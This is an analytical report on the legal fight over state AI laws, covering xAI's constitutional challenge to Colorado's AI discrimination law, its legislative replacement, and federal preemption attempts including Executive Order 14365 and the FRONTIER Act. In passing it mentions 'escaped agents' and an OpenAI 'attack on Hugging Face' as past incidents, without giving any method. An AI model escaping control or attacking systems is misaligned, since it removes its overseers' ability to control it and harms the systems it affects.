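China's provinces have no constitutional powers of their own, and their internet regulators carry out national policy. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the government. The company applies to its provincial office, which checks the company's tests of what the model will say, including its refusals to answer forbidden questions, and then passes the application to the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. If a service runs on a model that the national regulator has already accepted, the provincial office can register it without a full filing. By the end of 2024, the national regulator had accepted 302 services and local offices had registered another 105.

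A provincial official in China can delay a chatbot's launch, which no US state official can do under a frontier AI law. But Beijing could take this power away at any time, and a province cannot use it to pursue a policy different from Beijing's.

### How far a province can reach without a developer

Québec, British Columbia and Alberta do more than set terms for local sale, because their privacy laws protect the people whose data a company uses, wherever it trains its models. These laws cover personal information but not the dangers that SB 53 addresses. A privacy commissioner could object to a model that memorised patients' records, but would have no obvious basis for objecting to one that could help design a weapon. A province probably has the constitutional authority to pass its own safety law, at least for services offered to its residents.

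Québec would find it harder to collect a fine from an American developer than to impose one, because American courts generally refuse to enforce other countries' fines. It would have to find money or property within its reach. American courts are much more willing to enforce ordinary damages awards, so a Canadian injury judgment against OpenAI would be easier to collect in California than a Canadian penalty.

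A company can also leave. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in revenue earns 1 percent of it, or $500 million, in Québec. The maximum fine would equal four years of its sales there, so it might do better to withdraw if it could not comply cheaply. Meta has done something similar, blocking news on Facebook and Instagram throughout Canada since August 2023 to avoid paying publishers under a federal law.

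## The court challenge to Colorado's AI law

American states have to defend their AI laws against constitutional claims that Canadian provinces mostly don't face. The broadest challenge so far is to SB 24-205, a 2024 Colorado law against AI systems that discriminate in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. Although the law does not deal with catastrophic risk, xAI challenged it with most of the constitutional arguments that a frontier developer could use against a state safety law. No judge has ruled on them, because the legislature replaced the law five weeks after xAI sued.

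### What the 2024 law required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covers "high-risk" AI systems, which make a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident or are a substantial factor in one. Consequential decisions concern education, employment, lending, housing, insurance, health care, legal services and essential government services. The bill defines "algorithmic discrimination" as unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from the use of AI and disfavours people because of their race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait.

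If a Denver bank used software built to rank loan applicants, Colorado's AI law required the software's developer to take reasonable care to protect consumers from foreseeable discrimination. The developer had to give the bank documents on the training data, known limitations and bias testing, and publish a summary of how it managed the risk. If it learned that the system had probably discriminated, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general. The bank, as a "deployer", had to run a risk-management programme, assess the system every year, tell applicants about the AI, and give those it refused the main reasons and a chance to appeal.

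The law exempted chatbots whose terms of use prohibited discriminatory or harmful content, unless they became a substantial factor in a consequential decision. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) classifies Grok as high-risk because customers use it for such decisions. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, by seeking injunctions and penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

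Governor Jared Polis signed the law in May 2024 while objecting that it regulated results "regardless of intent". Weeks later he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's main sponsor promised to revise it, but legislators could not agree on how. In August 2025 the legislature moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026 and changed nothing else. That month Weiser, who would have to enforce the law, called it "really problematic". KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) reported that xAI's complaint quotes Polis, Weiser and other senior Democrats who had pressed for the delay.

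### xAI's six claims

xAI sued Weiser in federal court on 9 April 2026. Its first claim is that training a model is a form of speech. Choosing data and tuning answers, it argues, expresses a view about what an AI should say, much as a social media company does when it decides which posts to promote. To prevent discriminatory results, xAI would have to rebalance its data or retrain Grok, so the state would be rewriting its message. If a court agreed, it would apply strict scrutiny, under which the state must prove that its law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. Few laws pass.

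Colorado could reply that it was regulating lending and hiring. In 2006 the Supreme Court observed that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign without being a law about speech. This argument is strong for a system that scores loan applications. It is weaker for a general chatbot, because a change in training can affect its answers on every subject. But the statute limited a developer's duty to risks "arising from the intended and contracted uses" of its system, and the complaint's summary of xAI's obligations omits that limit.

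In its second claim, xAI challenges the required disclosures. Since *Zauderer* (1985), courts have applied a lenient test when a state requires a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells. xAI argues that its bias documents would not advertise anything, and that a statement about managing discrimination cannot be uncontroversial because Americans have always disagreed about what counts as discrimination. It adds that Colorado could test the models itself and publish the results.

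xAI's objection to the law's disclosure requirements is probably its strongest free-speech argument. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled for Musk's X against a California law that made social media companies report how they define and police hate speech. Colorado's best reply is that most of the documents would have gone to business customers who needed them to use the product lawfully, like a safety sheet for an industrial chemical.

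Third, xAI argues that the law regulated activity in other states. It protected Colorado residents wherever they were, so xAI could be liable if a clinic in another state used Grok to treat a visiting Coloradan. The Supreme Court's *Ross* decision rejected a near-automatic ban on state laws that have effects in other states, but a footnote left room to challenge laws that directly regulate out-of-state transactions by people "with no connection to the State". That description does not fit xAI, which concedes that it does business in Colorado and has many registered users there. A judge could bar Colorado from applying the law in cases like the clinic's and leave the rest of it in force.

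The fourth claim is that the law fails the *Pike* test because its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefit. xAI says that it would have to change Grok nationwide, and that the benefit is speculative because the legislature made no findings and other laws already forbid discrimination. That last point also helps Colorado, because a company that already complies with those laws would have less to change.

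The fifth claim is vagueness, with xAI asking how far back "historical discrimination" goes and what "reasonable care" means. The objection to "reasonable care" is weak because juries have applied that standard in negligence cases for generations, but the statute gives no guidance on "historical discrimination."

Finally, xAI invokes the Equal Protection Clause, under which courts are deeply suspicious of any law that classifies people by race. SB 24-205 exempted AI used solely to expand a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI argues that this rewards developers for favouring some groups. The exemption was the part of the law most vulnerable to challenge, but it covered only widening the pool, not selecting from it, and it did not exempt anyone from federal civil-rights law. A judge could also have struck out the exemption and kept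 the rest of the law, which would have helped xAI very little.

### The Justice Department joins, and enforcement stops

On 24 April the Justice Department (2026) announced that it was joining the case on xAI's side, arguing only that the law violates equal protection. One reason, shown in the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, is that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government an automatic right to join an equal-protection case that its attorney general certifies as important. The judge allowed it to join the same day. According to National Law Review, this was the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the president's December 2025 order, which created a task force for such suits.

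*DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) summarises the Justice Department's two arguments. The first, which xAI had already made, is that the law's diversity exemption permits discrimination. The second is that the law compels discrimination, because a company liable for unintended disparities will adjust its system by race and sex to remove them.

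The second argument would affect far more than AI law. Federal law has held employers liable for some unintended disparities since 1971, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that federal housing law does too. Justice Scalia warned in 2009 that such liability might conflict with equal protection, but the court has never held that it does. Neither argument threatens California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, because they set no rules about how a model treats protected groups.

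The parties also asked the court on 24 April to suspend the case because legislators might soon replace the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed three days later. His order bars Weiser from even investigating violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI need not make that request until 28 days after Weiser finishes writing rules. The order covers any replacement law that legislators passed in the same session, and its wording protects every company, not just xAI. Chung did not assess whether xAI's claims were sound.

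### What the legislature passed instead

Senators introduced a replacement on 1 May. It passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The text, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), keeps the notices and drops most of the rest:

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
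|---|---|---|
| Duty of care against discrimination | Developers and deployers | None |
| Yearly impact assessment | Deployers | None |
| Developer's report to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Developer's documents for customers | Include testing for bias | Cover uses, data and limitations |
| Human review after a refusal | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Diversity exemption | Yes | None |

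According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the maximum penalty is still $20,000 per violation. But until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a problem before suing. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, enough for 0.4 of a full-time employee.

A frontier developer can now avoid most of the law. It must supply documents only if it marketed, configured or contracted its technology for use in consequential decisions. A general chatbot is exempt if its maker does not intend it for such decisions and its terms of use forbid that use, so xAI could probably exempt the consumer version of Grok by adding a sentence to its terms.

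Under Colorado's AI law, when an AI decision violates the state's existing anti-discrimination law, the court must divide the fault between the developer and the deployer. Any contract that makes one of them pay for the other's share is void, so a developer that sells a hiring tool cannot make the employer pay for the developer's mistakes.

It is unclear which law is in force. ArentFox Schiff says that Colorado scrapped the 2024 law before it could take effect on 30 June, but the new act's final provisions do not repeal that law until 1 January 2027. Read literally, they mean that the old duties have applied since 30 June and will expire at the end of December, although Chung's order stops Weiser from enforcing them.

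The new law will also take effect without enforcement at first. Weiser must finish his rules by 1 January, and they were still in draft at a hearing on 26 October. If he adopts them on 31 December, xAI has until 28 January to ask for an injunction. If the judge then takes about two months, as a California judge did in xAI's suit there, enforcement could not begin before about mid-April, and Weiser could never pursue earlier violations. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* predicts that both xAI and the Justice Department will challenge the new law.

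Companies still want more time to comply. Weiser has said that he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) replied for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that such a statement does not bind Weiser, and asked for 12 months after the final rules. Technology and banking groups made similar requests at the hearing, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

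### Struck down or weakened?

A court can strike down a state law, or the legislature can weaken it while a suit is pending. Either outcome helps the company that sued, but the two affect other states differently.

In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-made election material as a violation of the First Amendment. His opinion does not bind judges elsewhere, but companies can cite it against similar laws, and California cannot simply pass the same text again. Colorado's case produced no such opinion, so another state could copy SB 24-205 word for word, and Colorado could bring it back. xAI avoided the risk of a ruling upholding state anti-discrimination rules for AI, which would have helped every state with a similar law.

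Colorado's Democrats had been trying to rewrite the law since June 2024, so the suit does not fully explain its replacement. McDermott traces the replacement to a working group that Polis convened in autumn 2025. *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (Vivek, 2026), a summary by the legislature's staff, mentions several task forces but no lawsuit. The law's 30 June start date would have forced a decision even without the suit. But when xAI sued, about a month before the session ended, nobody had introduced a bill. National Law Review credits the effort partly to pressure from the Trump administration. The suit and the intervention probably hastened the rewrite and made it harder for supporters of the old law to resist the changes.

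The outcome of a court challenge also depends on who defends the law. Weiser, who disliked it, did not oppose the Justice Department's intervention and agreed to a pause that gave up months of enforcement. An attorney general who supported the law might have asked for a ruling.

Colorado may also have weakened the law without ending the conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, thinks the rewrite may make some or all of xAI's claims moot (*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*). But a federal proposal against state AI laws still listed the repealed law as a target in July (Sequeira 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

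### xAI's suits in California and Minnesota

xAI's challenge to California's training-data law, AB 2013, got as far as a ruling on an injunction. Judge Bernal's criticism that xAI relied on generalisations is most damaging to its property claim. A company that says a law takes its trade secrets has to show which secrets would come out, and under AB 2013 the company writes the summary itself.

xAI filed its Colorado complaint five weeks later. It describes Grok's customers and the engineering changes that compliance would need, which may be a response to that ruling. Even if xAI wins its appeal in the Ninth Circuit, Colorado is in the Tenth, whose judges need not follow that decision. The laws also differ. AB 2013 asks what is in a dataset, while SB 24-205 asked a company to describe its conduct using the state's own definition of discrimination.

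Minnesota has banned AI "nudification", which produces realistic images of intimate body parts not shown in the original picture, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the judge refused an injunction on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law passed, and that the judge did not discuss whether the ban was constitutional. xAI has appealed, and the California and Minnesota laws have stayed in force.

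### Which state rules look safe

Required disclosures seem most likely to survive a court challenge when they concern facts the company already knows. Confidential reports to a state agency seem safer still, because the company tells the public nothing, and businesses already send regulators accident reports and tax returns. xAI makes the strongest argument against disclosure rules, that a state can hide an opinion in a definition. SB 53 is less vulnerable to this argument than SB 24-205 was, because it defines catastrophic risk largely by deaths and dollar losses. Its requirement that companies publish risk forecasts remains the weak point because of the Ninth Circuit's climate ruling.

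Rules about design vary more in how likely they are to survive in court. A state that tells a developer what its model should say about race, history or politics is regulating content and would probably lose. Requirements to protect model weights from theft, keep test agents off the internet or install a working shutdown control apply regardless of what the model says. Courts usually uphold such rules if they serve an important purpose without restricting much more speech than necessary.

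A requirement that models refuse to help build biological weapons falls between these. It restricts content, but a state's interest in preventing mass deaths is about as compelling as any it could have, and a judge might also treat detailed help with a crime as unprotected speech. The developer's best argument is that the rule would make its model refuse legitimate researchers too.

The Commerce Clause is a bigger threat to design rules than to disclosure rules because it is difficult to build a separate model for one state. California is in a better position than Colorado to defend design rules. When Colorado regulates training, it reaches into other states, but California would mostly be regulating companies whose managers make those decisions in California. A developer with its head office in San Francisco would struggle to argue that California was regulating outsiders. xAI, whose parent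 is now in Texas and which trains models in Tennessee, could argue this more plausibly.

A ban on release is the kind of rule most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, though no court has ruled on a general one. Courts are most hostile to orders that stop speech before it happens. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and in 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A developer would argue that a model's answers, and the code that produces them, deserve the same protection. Not every judge would agree, since Judge Conway refused to treat a chatbot's words as speech at an early stage of the *Garcia* case.

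The best precedent for a state that wants to block a model is the TikTok case. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a federal law that banned the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The court assumed that the First Amendment applied, but used intermediate scrutiny because Congress was worried about China's access to users' data, not about what people posted. A state could argue that it was blocking a model for what the model can do, such as break into hospital networks. It would have less claim to deference on national security than Congress, so it would need strong evidence about the particular model. To survive a Commerce Clause challenge, a ban would also need a territorial limit like the one in Texas's request against OpenAI.

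## Washington's attempts to override state AI laws

Congress could displace all state AI laws with one statute, whereas a company's lawsuit can defeat only the law it challenges. Republican leaders and the White House have sought such a statute since spring 2025, but Congress had not passed one by early December 2026.

### The moratorium that the Senate removed

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) explains that the clause covered laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but not laws that made AI easier to adopt. The clause included no federal safety rules to replace the state laws.

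A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but each clause must affect federal spending or revenue. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore turned the moratorium on state AI laws into a condition on broadband grants. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with him, then abandoned it because she thought it would weaken state protections for children and musicians. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

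Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, had asked Congress to drop the moratorium, as had 40 attorneys general from both parties. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls the vote "a clear rejection" of it. The margin was larger than the actual opposition, since Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium after his deal collapsed.

Supporters tried again that November, when House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025). President Trump posted that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Thirty-six attorneys general objected, and in early December the leaders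 left preemption out of the bill. Trump signed an executive order on the subject days later.

### What the order tells federal agencies to do

Executive Order 14365, dated 11 December 2025, gives instructions to several parts of the federal government. The text, Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), includes these:

- The Justice Department must set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
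- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days, which meant by 11 March 2026.
- Commerce must deny the listed states part of a federal broadband fund, and other agencies must consider similar conditions on their grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms, must consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
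- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when federal law on deceptive practices overrides a state law that makes a model alter truthful answers.
- White House advisers must draft a statute to preempt state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy.

The draft statute may not override otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on computing and data-centre infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on the state's own purchase and use of AI. The order allows further exemptions. These limits apply only to the proposed legislation, so nothing in the order stops the task force from suing over a child-safety law.

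The order does not define a "State AI law". Its list of exemptions omits consumer-protection statutes, injury law and charity supervision, though these are not AI laws in any ordinary sense. California was the most exposed to the order because it has enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

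### Why an order cannot displace a state law

The Constitution places itself, federal statutes and treaties above state law. An executive order instructs federal officials, so it can tell them to oppose a state law but cannot cancel one. SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks after Trump signed the order. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, wrote that the president lacks authority to "eliminate" state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, made much the same point.

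The Justice Department can sue, but the order does not change the legal questions a judge will consider. When the department joined xAI's case against Colorado, it relied on the Equal Protection Clause, not on the order.

A federal agency can sometimes displace state law through its rules, but only within the powers Congress gave it. In 2019 a federal appeals court struck down the FCC's attempt to bar all state net-neutrality laws, which stop internet providers from favouring some websites, because the agency had given up its power to regulate in that field. California's net-neutrality law took effect in 2021. AI models are further from the FCC's usual work than internet providers are.

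The FTC acted first, voting 2 to 0 on 1 July 2026 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement, nearly four months after the order's deadline. According to Broadband Breakfast, the statement treats a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The theory is that a state forces a company to deceive its customers when it makes the company's model change a truthful answer. EPIC replied that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law".

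EPIC's argument is probably the stronger one. A policy statement explains how an agency interprets the law but does not bind anyone, and since 2024 courts have not had to defer to such interpretations. States have also enforced their own bans on deception alongside the federal one for decades. Even if a court accepted the theory, it would affect few frontier AI laws, because neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a model to give particular answers.

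Grant conditions can work without any change in the law if a state decides the money is worth more than its statute. In 1987 the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of highway money from states that allowed drinking under 21, because the condition was clear, mild and related to road safety. In 2012 it stopped Congress from threatening to withhold all of a state's existing Medicaid money. The AI condition has a more basic weakness, because Congress attached no condition about AI when it created the broadband fund in 2021. The order tries to connect AI laws to broadband by requiring Commerce to describe how a fragmented set of them threatens the spread of fast internet.

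The threat to withhold broadband money is also small for California, the state that matters most. Its entire share of the fund was about $1.9 billion, spread over several years, and its annual budget is around $320 billion. The order applies only to the part of that share not needed for building networks. A poor rural state would feel the loss more, but if it has no frontier developer, it also gives up less by dropping its AI laws.

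The other part of the order is potentially broader. Agencies may ask a state that already has an AI law to sign "a binding agreement" not to enforce it while the state receives a grant. An attorney general who dislikes the law might sign willingly, which would stop enforcement without a repeal.

The White House has also pressured Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah (MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026)). It needs no legal authority to do this. Even so, states were increasingly passing AI laws by June 2026 despite Trump's warning (ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026)).

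### From a White House framework to a bipartisan draft

On 20 March 2026 the White House published the legislative framework that the order had called for, seeking a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called the framework "light on protection". Senator Blackburn released her own draft that month. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* describes her draft as a much larger bargain, which would put a duty of care on AI developers and end Section 230's protection for websites. In *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, Manatt considered the draft unlikely to advance in that form.

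Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the more serious proposal on 4 June. Their Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft, would stop states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. In return, it would create federal duties, many of them copied from SB 53. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office lists published safety frameworks, reports on new models, incident reports within 15 days, and fines of up to $1 million a day. Federally licensed organisations would audit large developers, every six months according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

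The draft would also let state attorneys general seek injunctions under the federal law and opt to receive incident reports and audits. Iowa's attorney general, for example, could then enforce frontier safety rules that Iowa's legislature never passed.

How much state law the draft would override depends on its definition of "development". The definition, quoted in Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), covers what a developer does to a model before deployment, including setting training objectives, changing its weights and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. Bullock doubts that a court would apply this only to the three frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's office itself thought the draft would override California's training-data law, AB 2013, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The draft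 spares rules about deployment, but it could still override a chatbot law that required a company to retrain its model to protect teenagers.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July the same sponsors introduced a shorter bill, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), with much narrower preemption. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and incident reporting. It would expressly preserve general laws that do not target AI developers, rules for businesses and people who use AI, laws protecting minors, and state purchasing.

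The July bill would therefore remove the powers states have used over frontier developers and leave some they have declined to use. New York's original RAISE Act banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models. Such a ban is not a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports, so the July bill would apparently allow it. The June draft would have blocked it for three years. The July bill would also let states adopt some of Governor Newsom's November proposals. They could set baseline safety standards or create a shutdown power, but could not require outside oversight of catastrophic risk. A developer might argue that a state shutdown power conflicts with the bill's federal one.

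The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation could lead to prison.

The federal bill's definition of a critical safety incident includes "loss of control" of a model and does not require anyone to be hurt. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face fell below SB 53's reporting threshold but would probably have counted under the federal bill.

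Three features of the July text would trouble a state's lawyers. First, it gives large developers a year after enactment to publish a safety framework but does not delay preemption, so California might lose SB 53's framework requirement up to a year before the federal one applied. Second, the word "new" is ambiguous. California could argue that SB 53 is an old obligation, and companies would answer that the bill forbids states to "enforce" as well as "adopt" the laws it covers. Third, Section 9, which contains the preemption clause, has no expiry date, unlike the June draft.

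### What would happen to each state power

The table applies both texts to the powers in the earlier cases. Where an entry is uncertain, a court would have to settle it.

| State power | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on OpenAI's restructuring | Stay | Stay |
| SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 | Blocked for three years | Risk disclosure, audit and incident duties blocked |
| Training-data summaries (AB 2013) | Blocked for three years | Probably stay |
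| Consumer and nuisance suits | Stay, but orders about training uncertain | Stay, but orders for outside audits uncertain |
| Injury suits | Stay | Stay |
| Rules on the content of insurance policies | Stay | Stay |
| Compulsory insurance for developers | Uncertain | Probably stays |
| State purchasing terms | Probably stay | Stay |
| Land and electricity for data centres | Stay | Stay |
| Chatbot rules protecting children | Stay unless they dictate training | Stay |

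The OpenAI conditions look safe because they rest on general charity law and OpenAI agreed to them. In a 1995 case about frequent-flyer miles, the Supreme Court held that a federal law preempting state regulation of airlines did not stop passengers from enforcing an airline's own promises. An attorney general enforcing the California memorandum could make the same argument.

The July bill could block some of the remedies in the suits over ChatGPT and the escaped agents. Florida, Texas and California all rely on general law, which both texts leave in place. But Texas wants a court-approved evaluator to review OpenAI's new models, and an abatement order in California might require an outside auditor. The July bill covers any state "order" on third-party auditing. OpenAI would argue that an order naming one AI company targets AI developers, and the states would reply that the underlying statute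 applies to everyone. The penalties and the orders about advertising would survive either way.

Federal safety rules could also block some injury suits. In 2000 the Supreme Court held that a clause preserving ordinary injury suits did not save a claim that conflicted with a federal safety rule. That rule gave carmakers a choice of restraints instead of requiring airbags. If Commerce wrote detailed rules on frontier safety, a developer that had followed them might try the same defence.

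### The case for one national rule

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would benefit the federal government by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, so it is weak evidence of what a company now spends on compliance.

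The cost argument is strongest for a small firm that sells hiring or lending software in many states and must follow different rules in each. It is weaker for frontier developers, because the California and New York laws closely resemble each other. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. Few of them concern model development, so the Obernolte-Trahan proposals would leave most of them in place.

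National security is a better argument for overriding state laws. Bullock points out that the federal government has far more technical staff, money and regulatory experience than any state, and that building the capacity to supervise frontier AI will take time. It also has powers that states lack. On 12 June the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock argues that Congress should replace such improvised measures with a proper legal framework. The national security argument supports passing a federal law, but not necessarily removing state ones. SB 53 already lets California accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own.

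The sponsors emphasise that one state's AI law can affect people who have no vote there. They wrote in an op-ed, quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), that the most advanced systems "are built in one state and used in all 50". If a developer changes its training to satisfy California, people in Ohio get the changed model too. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supports the draft, added that a patchwork of state laws would help China (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026)).

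OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 to shield AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with federal evaluators. In August 2026 it asked for a tougher California law. These requests can be consistent, since a company can want a single federal rule and still want to shape the state law it must follow in the meantime. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, targeted RAISE sponsor Alex Bores when he ran for Congress. Some Democrats also want a national rule. When Governor Polis signed Colorado's 2024 law, he urged Congress to replace state rules with a single federal approach.

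### The case for state authority

The simplest argument for state laws is that Congress has not passed a law of its own. If the 2025 moratorium had become law, states could not have enforced SB 53 or RAISE, and no federal duty would have replaced them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the moratorium for much the same reason, calling it too blunt. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) makes a similar objection to the June draft, arguing that the bill would leave oversight largely to a federal government that has repeatedly failed to act.

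State laws also give Congress provisions to copy. Bullock notes that the June draft copies some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53. Illinois required outside audits before any federal law did, and its experience could show whether a paid auditor will criticise its client. Three years without state laws would end such experiments just as the technology is changing fastest. Supporters of preemption answer that state experiments on a product sold nationwide also affect people in states that chose not to try them.

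State officials answer to local voters, and many are already enforcing their laws against OpenAI. Governors of both parties have defended their states' independence. Connecticut's Ned Lamont, a Democrat, signed a broad AI law after the trade group CCIA asked him to veto it. Republicans Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and Ron DeSantis of Florida resisted a president from their own party.

Bullock falls between the two camps. He calls the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but "net-negative as written" because it would displace too much state law. He would accept preemption that removed only state rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, incident reporting and audits, and replaced each with a working federal equivalent. The July bill comes close to meeting those conditions, apart from the possible one-year gap.

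### After the midterms

Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January 2027 (Smith, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). Many House Democrats already disliked the June draft, which their commission on AI said "does not meet the enormity" of the problem (McGuireWoods, *The Great American AI Act*, 2026). On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a rewritten FRONTIER Act that would set a floor, overriding weaker state laws but leaving stronger ones in place. She had not published the full text by the end of the month.

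The federal minimum wage works this way, but wages are easy to compare because each is a single number. If the federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, as the June draft did, New York's 72-hour deadline would stand but another state's 30-day deadline would not. The result is less clear for a law that is stricter on one point and weaker on another. New York's law has a shorter deadline than California's but, unlike California's, no whistleblower protection. Congress would have to say whether courts should compare laws clause by clause or as a whole, and who decides.

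A federal floor would answer most of the states' objections but would give industry much less than it wants. A developer would still have to follow the strictest state's rule on each point, in addition to the federal rules. CCIA was not among the organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the July bill, even though that bill had stronger preemption.

Even after the change in Congress, Democrats cannot pass a federal AI law alone. Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies (Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026)), and in the autumn Trump set out a framework under which the industry would regulate itself. That voluntary framework displaces no state law, but it suggests that he would resist a bill that added federal duties and kept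 the state ones. Most Senate bills also need 60 votes, so either party can block the other's version.

The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Bills that haven't passed expire at the end of each Congress, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January. Jung, who works at TechFreedom, a group that favours light regulation, argues that preemption will require a bipartisan deal, and the election has allowed Democrats to demand more in return. The most likely result for 2027 is probably no preemption statute. A large AI accident could change that quickly, and so could a deal attached to a must-pass bill.

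Until then, the administration can continue to sue, attach conditions to grants and press Republican governors, none of which requires Congress to act.
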